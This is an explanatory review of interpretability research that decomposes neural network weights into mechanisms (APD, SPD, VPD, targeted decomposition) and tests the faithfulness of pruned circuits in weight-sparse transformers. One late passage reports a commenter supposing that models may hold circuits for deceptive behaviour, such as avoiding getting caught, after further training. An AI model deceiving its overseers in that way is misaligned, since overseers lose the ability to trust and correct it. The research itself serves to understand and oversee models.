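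W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

C can be larger than the rank of W, which is necessary if the network has more mechanisms than dimensions. In the 100-input network, specifying a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers, while specifying a full APD component takes 100,000.

SPD replaces the attributions with a causal importance that it learns to predict. Each subcomponent has its own tiny neural network for this, with a single hidden layer. For a given input, training goes as follows:

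1. Compute v·h, the amount of the incoming activations h that the subcomponent reads.
2. Feed this one number to the tiny network, which returns the causal importance g, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Draw r at random and multiply the subcomponent by the mask g + (1 − g)r, as in the masking test.
4. Run the network on the masked subcomponents and compare its output with the original.

Over many steps this samples the every-subset criterion at random, so SPD trains directly on the effect of ablations and not on a gradient's prediction of it. The full loss is

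L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_all + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ

The first term again compares the sum of the subcomponents with the original weights. L_all is the output error when every matrix is masked at once, and L_layer is the error when one matrix is masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes each g towards zero, so g should stay high only where masking the subcomponent would damage the output. Without this term, SPD could assign full importance to every subcomponent and reproduce the network perfectly.

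This penalty applies to the importances rather than the size of the pieces, so it doesn't shrink the weights as APD's does. If g is 0.95 instead of 1, the mask can be anything from 0.95 to 1, but the subcomponent keeps its full length. Splitting a necessary piece in two doubles the penalty under SPD, because both halves are still necessary and each has an importance of about 1. A penalty on the squared sizes of the pieces would instead fall from 1 to 0.5 if two pieces of size 0.5 replaced one of size 1.

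On the five-feature and forty-feature networks, the pieces were within about 1 per cent of the right length. Bushnaq et al. then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix into the bottleneck, which passes the hidden activations on unchanged. The network needs the whole of this matrix on nearly every input. This tested whether SPD would split the matrix into specialised pieces, one for each feature, as methods that decompose activations tend to do when they have room for more features. With room for 20 subcomponents, SPD used two for the identity matrix, the smallest number that can add up to a matrix of rank two. It also found the usual five for W. APD failed on this network.

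Bushnaq et al. explain that extra pieces would stop the components from adding up to the original weights, but this can't be the whole reason. If w₁ to w₅ are the five directions of the pentagon, each of length 1, the five pieces 0.4·wwᵀ add up exactly to the identity matrix. The penalty on importance rules these pieces out because none is specialised. When feature 1 is active, the other four directions all overlap with it, by 0.31 or −0.81, so the network needs all five pieces when two would be enough.

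This table summarises how the three methods did on the toy networks that at least two of them share, together with the identity-matrix test and a three-layer network:

| Network | L3D | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | Five directions, 19% error | Five components, 11% too short | Five subcomponents, 1% too short |
| Forty features in ten dimensions | – | 6.5% too short | 1% too long |
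| Five features plus identity matrix | – | Failed | Five subcomponents plus two |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | – | 100 pieces in both matrices | 100 pieces going in, one of rank 50 coming out |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | – | Similar, with more mixed components | Same pattern across both layers |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | – | Struggled | Same pattern, depending on the random seed |

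### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The last three rows concern networks whose task involves more functions than they have neurons. Braun et al. designed the one-layer and two-layer versions, and Bushnaq et al. added the three-layer one. In the one-layer version, each of 100 inputs is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network should output x + ReLU(x). The network gives every input a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, adds the results of 50 ReLU neurons, and reads each output along the direction of its input. The residual stream supplies approximately x, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x). Braun et al. called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was the same as "computation in superposition", the established term.

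APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun et al. tested these components by removing random halves of them. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. In some cases, removing supposedly unrelated components also raised the error considerably, because a few components helped compute the output for a second input.

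For the matrix leading into the neurons, SPD produced 100 subcomponents, one for each input, as APD had. For the matrix leading out of them, APD had also produced 100 pieces, but SPD produced 50 subcomponents that were nearly always important together, in effect a single piece of rank 50.

SPD's answer is plausible given the number of dimensions. The 100 inputs have nearly perpendicular directions in the 1,000-dimensional residual stream, so 100 subcomponents can each read one input and ignore the rest. The matrix leading out reads the activations of only 50 neurons. No direction in 50 dimensions can be perpendicular to the activations that 99 other inputs produce, unless those activations span fewer than 50 dimensions. A subcomponent meant for one input would therefore also respond to others. That response might be weak, in which case the answer depends on how much error one tolerates.

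When Bushnaq et al. set the penalty on importance too high, SPD also split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per input. They reject this split because the importances fall well below 1 and the output error is high, and they attribute APD's result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. That is probably right, but they also say they were originally unsure what the true mechanisms in this matrix were, so the toy network had no known answer on this point to check the methods against.

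When Braun et al. divided the 50 neurons between two layers, APD still found components that spanned both, though more of them mixed two functions. SPD worked with both two and three layers. Each of its subcomponents belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group them afterwards. That was easy here because the subcomponents for one function are all important on the same input, but Bushnaq et al. acknowledge that larger models will need an automatic method. SPD is also still biased towards mechanisms that fit into one layer, because a mechanism spread over three layers needs more subcomponents and so gets a higher penalty.

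### Does the network compute in superposition?

The compressed-computation network looked like a good test because it seemed to do better than a simple solution, in which a network assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The simple solution's squared error would be zero for half the inputs and 1/6 for the rest, or 0.0833 on average for an active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs roughly alike.

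In June 2025 Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argued that this advantage comes from an accident of the design. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had helped to create the original network. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions aren't exactly perpendicular, and two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Each output therefore picks up a little of every other active input from the residual stream, and the neurons have to correct for this. In effect, their target for output i is

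ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j

where the mixing matrix M describes the overlaps. One would expect this extra job to make the task harder, but Bhagat and colleagues found that it makes a lower error possible.

Bhagat et al. removed the residual stream and trained the 50 neurons on this target directly, so that they could choose M. With M set to zero, the network's error never fell below 0.0833. As they increased the size of M from zero, the error fell almost linearly, then rose again at large values. Braun et al. had suspected that the residual stream only helped with training. To check this, Bhagat et al. trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it, and the error immediately jumped to 0.0833 or above. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write within a 50-dimensional space determined by M. Weights that they constructed from M without training also brought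 the error below 0.0833, though not as far below as the trained weights did.

They haven't fully worked out how the trained network does it, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that it has found an efficient way to compute 100 separate ReLUs.

The ablation results for APD still hold, since removing an input's component spoils that input's output and affects the other outputs much less. But the network is no longer evidence that these methods can separate circuits for more functions than there are neurons. Bushnaq et al. refer readers to the challenge in a footnote and still use the network as a test.

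A commenter on the post replied that the problem may be the squared error. Computation in superposition computes many things imprecisely, and squared error favors a network that gets half of them exactly right. Suppose a network can have either an error of 1 on half the inputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.50 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so training favors ignoring half the inputs. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.50 and 0.32, so training favors the second case.

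The commenter suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more, and this works. 50 neurons learn all 100 functions about equally well when the residual connection is removed and the loss is the average fourth power of the error. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the outgoing weights produce the result from mostly the same set. This version is a better test for decomposition methods because researchers worked out its mechanism without using one.

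### From toy transformers to two sentences

APD and SPD had so far split only networks without attention. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers, which required changing how it predicts causal importance. In a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager, a subcomponent may get the same number from both occurrences of "bank", although only the second matters for what follows. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention layer so that the prediction can take the other tokens into account.

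Their toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each. Its input is 64 tokens, with a marker at a random position and again at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the first marker. The expected solution is a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a second-layer induction head of the kind described earlier.

SPD found this circuit with very few subcomponents. Each head has a query and a key matrix, which determine where it attends, and a value matrix, which determines what it copies. Five of these six matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, presumably because it has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to copy.

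The decomposed network's outputs were almost identical to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. The second layer's attention pattern also matched closely, with a divergence of 0.002, but the first layer's differed by 0.385. This difference may lie at positions where attention has no effect on the answer, but we can't tell from the average. The result still shows that matching outputs don't guarantee matching internal steps, even in a network this small.

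Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, using only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, SPD can invent a mechanism instead of finding the ones the model uses. Most of the weights are unused on both sentences, so SPD can turn them into, for example, a few subcomponents in the last layer that just write "golf", and label everything else unimportant. To discourage this, they replaced a random subset of the layers with their decomposed versions at each training step and kept the original weights in the others. An invented mechanism then can't depend on the rest of the decomposition being present, and may interfere with the original weights.

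The split produced 96 active subcomponents. The small number isn't very informative, because nearly every direction is flat on two short sentences anyway. A better test was to remove particular directions from GPT-2's original weights. Two subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer were important only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's subcomponents made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other athlete or on 100 unrelated facts. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered Tiger Woods.

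Christensen and Smith conclude that some facts may originate as early as the first feed-forward layer. But the experiment is equally consistent with these subcomponents helping the model recognise the name and later layers supplying the sport. Testing whether the edited model can still output other facts about Bryant, such as his nationality, would help distinguish between these explanations.

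## Splitting the weights of a small language model

The SPD experiment on GPT-2 used only two sentences. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first decomposition of a whole language model on general text, using a method called adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, because their earlier method was already called APD). VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned importances. SPD's random masks were enough for toy networks, but on language models they produced decompositions that looked good until an adversary chose the masks. The outputs could then become worse than random guesses.

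### Five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents on a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

L_adversarial and L_random both measure the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the masked model's, and they have equal weight. Both use the masks from the masking test, g + (1 − g)r, where r is random for L_random and chosen by the adversary for L_adversarial.

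Searching thoroughly for bad masks at every training step would be too slow, so VPD keeps the adversary's values of r from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that training could trap such an adversary in a poor local optimum, where it would no longer find real faults. When they evaluate a decomposition, they start a new adversary on each batch and give it more steps, but only one set of values for the whole batch.

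L_importance is the same penalty Σ gᵖ as in SPD, with an exponent p that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The high p at the start makes the optimisation easier, and lowering it brings the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

L_Δ deals with whatever the subcomponents leave out. For each matrix W, VPD defines a remainder

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

so that the subcomponents and the remainder always add up to the original weights. The remainder can have any rank, so a good deal of computation could hide in it. VPD prevents this by fixing its importance at zero on every input, which lets the adversary remove any share of it, and by penalising the squares of its entries.

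The loss includes L_frequency because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose u v_Aᵀ and u v_Bᵀ write to the same direction but respond to different kinds of text. Their sum, u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ, is also rank one. If no token needs both mechanisms, the merged matrix is needed on exactly as many tokens as the two separate ones in total, so separating them does not lower L_importance. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one job when the activation along v was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

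The extra penalty for each subcomponent is proportional to

s · log₂(1 + s)

where s is the sum of gᵖ over the tokens in a batch. If the merged piece has importance 1 on 512 tokens, this comes to 4,609. Two separate pieces with importance 1 on 256 tokens each cost only 4,099 together. Cutting a single mechanism into two halves that are both necessary on the same 512 tokens would cost 9,219, so the penalty doesn't reward splitting for its own sake. The justification comes from information theory: an error in a frequently used subcomponent does damage on more tokens, so one has to record its weights to more bits. The researchers also say they aren't confident that this penalty, or any of the others, is the best choice.

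VPD predicts the importances with a single transformer, whereas SPD used a tiny network for each subcomponent. The transformer takes as input the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at both earlier and later tokens. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

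### How well 205 pieces do the work

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They did not split the embedding matrix, but split the other 24 matrices, which hold 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. After the subcomponents were trained, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 of these had an importance above zero at a typical token.

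The first layer has 3,709 live subcomponents and the second has only 848. The second layer's feed-forward subcomponents also interact unusually often, and the researchers suspect that the layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

To see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, they measured its cross-entropy on new text with different parts kept:

| What is kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
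|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents and random shares of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it reached the same cross-entropy. Late training brings only small gains, so a difference of 0.01 corresponds to 18 per cent of the compute. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12 per cent of the way through training. The loss looks smaller when measured in probabilities, since the rise in cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

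Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. They caution that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally well.

The middle rows of the table are more worrying, because the model does better the more it keeps of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. If these did nothing, keeping random shares of them would give the same results as removing them all. VPD trains on random masks and never on complete removal, which may explain part of the difference, but the unimportant subcomponents do seem to be of some use collectively.

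The adversary finds a much bigger problem. On 128 sequences of 512 tokens, the KL divergence from the original model rose with the number of steps the adversary took:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has pushed the model's divergence far above that by changing only the masks of parts that VPD had labelled as wholly or partly unimportant.

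The results support the claim that the model can do without most of its subcomponents at a given token, with a noticeable loss in performance, if the ones removed are chosen at random or only slightly adversarially. The stricter claim, that the model doesn't use these subcomponents at all, is false for this decomposition because they can't be removed in arbitrary combinations.

It's less clear how much of the damage reflects a fault in the decomposition. An unlimited adversary can exploit harmless interference between idle circuits, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. But these masks had to work on 128 sequences at once, so such noise is a less convincing explanation here. One could test this by applying the same masks to a new batch, where the damage should mostly disappear if the masks were tuned to noise, but not if they exploited a systematic fault. The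 researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, and don't know whether this one is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined into explanations of larger behaviours.

### One attention behaviour, several heads

Researchers have usually studied how a transformer moves information between tokens by looking at individual attention heads, though a computation may be spread over several heads. VPD decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer together, and does the same with the key matrices. Each query subcomponent therefore reads from one direction v and has a separate piece of u for each head.

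This makes it possible to split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. If x is the current token's vector and x′ an earlier token's, the contribution of query subcomponent q and key subcomponent k in one head is

(v_q·x) · (u_qᵀ R u_k) · (v_k·x′)

where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so one can calculate it without running the model.

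The second layer has a head that gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which have importances above zero on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention. This is good evidence that a single mechanism is spread over several heads, although it comes from the layer whose decomposition they trust least.

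The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and is important on 16 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads.

A third behaviour is that a direction can be degenerate on some inputs because of what another part of the network is doing. One query subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems" in nearly any sentence, but it is usually important only if a word like "it" or "there" came before, as in "there is". Removing it makes little difference in "he was". This is because its contribution is a product, and the last factor in the formula is close to zero when no earlier token activates a matching key, however strongly the query responds. In this case, local degeneracy does correspond to a conditional computation that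 one can describe in words. The detector is rather crude, and sometimes picks out an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

### From "princess" to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out which subcomponents are responsible for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for this prompt alone. They rewarded a high probability of "her" and penalised every subcomponent that stayed important. They ran this training once with random and adversarial masks, and once using only the importances as masks.

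With the adversary, 150 subcomponents survived, compared with only six without it. The six form two pathways. In one, four subcomponents detect that "princess" is female and pass this through attention in the last layer to the position of "lost". In the other, two subcomponents respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. Both pathways also appear among the strongest connections of the larger graph.

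The smaller graph is much easier to understand, and it even works when "lady" replaces "princess". The probabilities it gives to "her", however, depend heavily on the masks:

| Masks used for the test | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| The importances themselves | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they do not explain how the model avoids predicting other words, because pruning also removed the parts that favour those words. When the adversary restores a damaging selection of these parts, the prediction fails. Pruning with random masks left 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way.

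The adversary may create states that never occur in the intact model, so a second example checks the adversarial test against the original model. After "< u , v" the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of attention subcomponents in the second layer at the position of "v" lowered this to 0.015. When the same subcomponents were removed from the adversarially pruned graph, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 when the importances themselves served as masks. So in this case the adversarial test correctly indicated that the model needs these subcomponents, and the simpler test missed it.

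The 150-subcomponent graph is also an incomplete account. Under most masks it gives "her" a probability near 1, while the model gives it 0.586. This is partly because the researchers' pruning rewarded a high probability of "her" rather than a match to the model's probability.

They repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The adversarially pruned graph had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the princess graph appeared in it at the same positions. Pruning without the adversary again left six subcomponents. Those that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts for "princess", and running the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince graph gives "his". The model may therefore predict "his" by default, unless there is evidence that the person is female.

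These graphs show gradient-based estimates of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. They don't give the function that turns one activation into the next, so nobody could compute the model's output from a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations as incomplete.

### Against transcoders

The main alternative to VPD is the transcoder, a wide layer trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few of its units active at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can also write its results to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with either kind of transcoder, or with VPD's important subcomponents, and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. The rise was smaller with VPD for the same number of active pieces, whether they counted pieces per matrix, pieces per layer or individual weights.

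This comparison favours VPD, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. Some of these received the original model's activations as input during training. Others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The rise in cross-entropy then depended on whether the test matched the training:

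| | Tested on original activations | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD loses its overall advantage here. The best transcoders beat it on the test they were trained for but fail badly on the other. Those trained with errors passed on seem to have learned to correct one another's errors, which doesn't help when the errors are absent. VPD's stability across the two tests counts in its favour, though its training included many mixtures of masked and intact matrices, including some that resemble both tests.

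The number of subcomponents VPD uses also stays roughly the same when more are available. With half, twice and four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens each time. Transcoders used nearly all the units available, and often split one unit into several narrower ones. A language model also judged whether the texts activating each subcomponent had something in common. By this measure, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the units of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

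Different training runs, however, didn't find the same subcomponents. The researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from a run with a different random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the subcomponents read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. For the whole rank-one matrices, the average similarity was 0.28. Transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent across runs than VPD's individual directions, at 0.44 and 0.35, while those trained layer by layer were much more consistent, at 0.81 and 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They think it quite possible that a range of decompositions are equally faithful and that no single one is correct.

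### Making every emoticon look surprised

Editing is another way to test whether a subcomponent does what it seems to do. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. In one of them, they replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

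They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. The LoRA versions were trained to predict "o" after the same characters while changing other predictions as little as possible. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both.

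Goodfire, where most of the core researchers work, acknowledges this gap in its *Paper Summary* but still presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery. The evidence is weaker than that. The edit shows that the subcomponent's reading direction picks out emoticons, but it doesn't test the original writing direction, which the researchers discarded. They also admit that they chose the task because it looked easy. The manual edit needs no training examples of its own, but it needs the entire decomposition. LoRA's examples also came from the decomposition, since the researchers used the subcomponent's importance to find the emoticons.

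A later experiment, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained only one number, the factor that multiplies one German-related subcomponent. This was enough to destroy a 67-million-weight model's ability to predict German text.

### Decomposing only what one wants to explain

In their post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, are more cautious. They estimate that decomposing the largest language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answers to guide the engineering. They propose decomposing only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

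Running the old method on those inputs alone doesn't work well. Their activations occupy only part of the space, and the subcomponents are unconstrained in the other directions, so removing one has unpredictable effects on other text. Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to perform the computation without it. On general text, Δ always stays in place and performs the rest of the computation. Training penalizes importance on both streams, which pushes any mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need into Δ.

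On the toy network with 100 inputs, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three inputs and recovered exactly the three expected pieces of the incoming matrix in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. For the four-layer language model, they chose CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. Using about 7 per cent of VPD's computation, they found 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were important at a typical token. A model consisting only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

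Vigouroux and Sharkey's largest model has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the embeddings, three times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. They chose two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Decomposing the model on these prompts together with general text gave 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, removing the resulting subcomponents heavily damaged the model's predictions on other text.

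They also swapped the directions that matching subcomponents write to. As they had predicted, the model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions barely changed. They tried only two pairs, and both swaps worked. This is better evidence than the emoticon edit, because it uses the original writing directions and shows that each carries the expected answer. Training also did not optimise for this result. But the completions are short memorised sequences, which are about the easiest targets.

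The number of subcomponents that a prompt appears to use depends on what other text was included in the decomposition. On the same two prompts in the four-layer model, targeted decomposition found 77 subcomponents, while VPD's full decomposition has at least 1,708 in use. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two subcomponents of the same matrix can merge if they are always active together on the chosen inputs, with constant activations.

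Backup mechanisms also cause difficulty. If either of two parts can produce the answer, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey look for such cases by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a model that contains only the important subcomponents. In the backup pair described earlier, removing a from the full network changes nothing, but removing it from a circuit that contains only a eliminates the output.

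They first tried this on a small network trained to copy a number in two redundant ways, and found that the decomposition had missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary evidence of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for numpy and pandas. The test can detect only near-total backups, so it applies to a small fraction of subcomponents. A hidden second copy would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to erase a fact from a model.

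### Mechanisms that never rest

A commenter on the post by Bushnaq and colleagues questioned the assumption behind all these methods that each component matters at only a small share of tokens. The commenter argued that the most important circuits may be useful at many tokens. Examples were circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, or for reasoning about how to steer a story towards a happy ending. Such circuits might be needed at about one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but they would be active much more often if they were driving dangerous deception after further training.

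Bushnaq replied that the method can find components that are important at many positions, citing the query and key subcomponents behind previous-token attention, which are in use nearly all the time. He conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. In theory, he said, it should be able to separate circuits that are sometimes idle, because doing so lowers the training loss, unless the circuits are always idle together. He didn't know whether the optimisation would achieve this in practice for very common circuits.

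The reply is correct for one mechanism that is always on, but separating two is harder. Suppose two rank-one mechanisms in the same matrix are each needed, independently, at a share f of tokens. The correct split has 2f important subcomponents per token on average. A wrong split, in which each subcomponent mixes the two mechanisms, needs both subcomponents whenever either mechanism is in use, so it averages 2(1 − (1 − f)²). At f = 0.01 the correct split needs about half as many as the wrong one. It needs a third fewer at f = 0.5, 9 per cent fewer at f = 0.9, and only 1 per cent fewer at f = 0.99. If both mechanisms are needed at every token, the two splits need the same number, so the penalty on importance doesn't favour the correct split over any wrong one.

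The frequency penalty doesn't help separate mechanisms that are always running, because every subcomponent is equally frequent under either split. A decomposition could still reproduce the model's outputs and pass the adversarial test while mixing up these mechanisms. The query subcomponent for previous-token attention may be a mild example, because it also helps find the last punctuation mark. Inputs that leave one of the mechanisms inactive would solve the problem, but someone would have to know where to find them.

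## Pruned circuits that do the task in a different way

Parameter decomposition looks for new directions because the individual weights of an ordinary network are poor units of analysis. Another option is to train a network whose individual weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with mostly zero weights, then searched them for the circuits that perform particular tasks and found that these were small and easy to understand. A few months later, a replication showed that a circuit found this way can do its task by a method the full model doesn't use.

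### Small circuits in sparse models

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which discourages training from spreading one concept over many parts of the model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

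The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a task's circuit, they divided the model into very small nodes, such as single neurons and single entries of a head's query, key and value vectors. They then learned a number τ for every node. If τ is positive, the node works as usual. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the pretraining data, as in mean ablation. The weights don't change, and the same nodes stay in the circuit for every token of every prompt. Training adjusts the τ values to minimise

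task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of a node. A tiny change in τ usually leaves the choice of nodes as it was, so the true gradient of the task loss is zero, and the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They looked for the smallest circuit with a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on code. By the standard of mean ablation, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact.

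The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

The best evidence that a pruned circuit can work the way the full model does comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Pruning doesn't guarantee that the full model does the same, but if it does, a long list should dilute the signal, and stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. The unpruned model made the errors this predicts. It closed long nested lists with one bracket too few, and a misleading comment made it close a flat list with two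 brackets.

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing activations outside their normal range should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but pruning searches for ablations that improve performance.

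### Comparing the circuit with the model

In February 2026 Jacob Drori published a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple English stories, then pruned them on three tasks, setting removed activations to zero. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched what the original models did.

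In one experiment, a pronoun task was changed so that the required next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A model trained on stories would have no reason to learn this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability above 0.95 for the required word. The normal task, where the next word is "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But if 30 nodes can perform a task the model never learned, then a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

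Pruning for the normal pronoun task removed an important attention pattern. In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. Someone studying the circuit would learn how the head represents gender, but not that the model has to locate the name first.

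Some nodes also changed roles. In a circuit for a task with two names, one node's activation at the last token was positive only if the first name was female, and the node lowered the score of "him". In the original model, its activation there did not depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. A third responded to male names in the original model but to female names after pruning. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the circuit would be wrong about what they do in the original model.

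The two-name task also showed how circuits can fail on new inputs. Its prompts look like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. If the second name is also male, such as alex, the first rule still gives "him" but the second wrongly gives "her".

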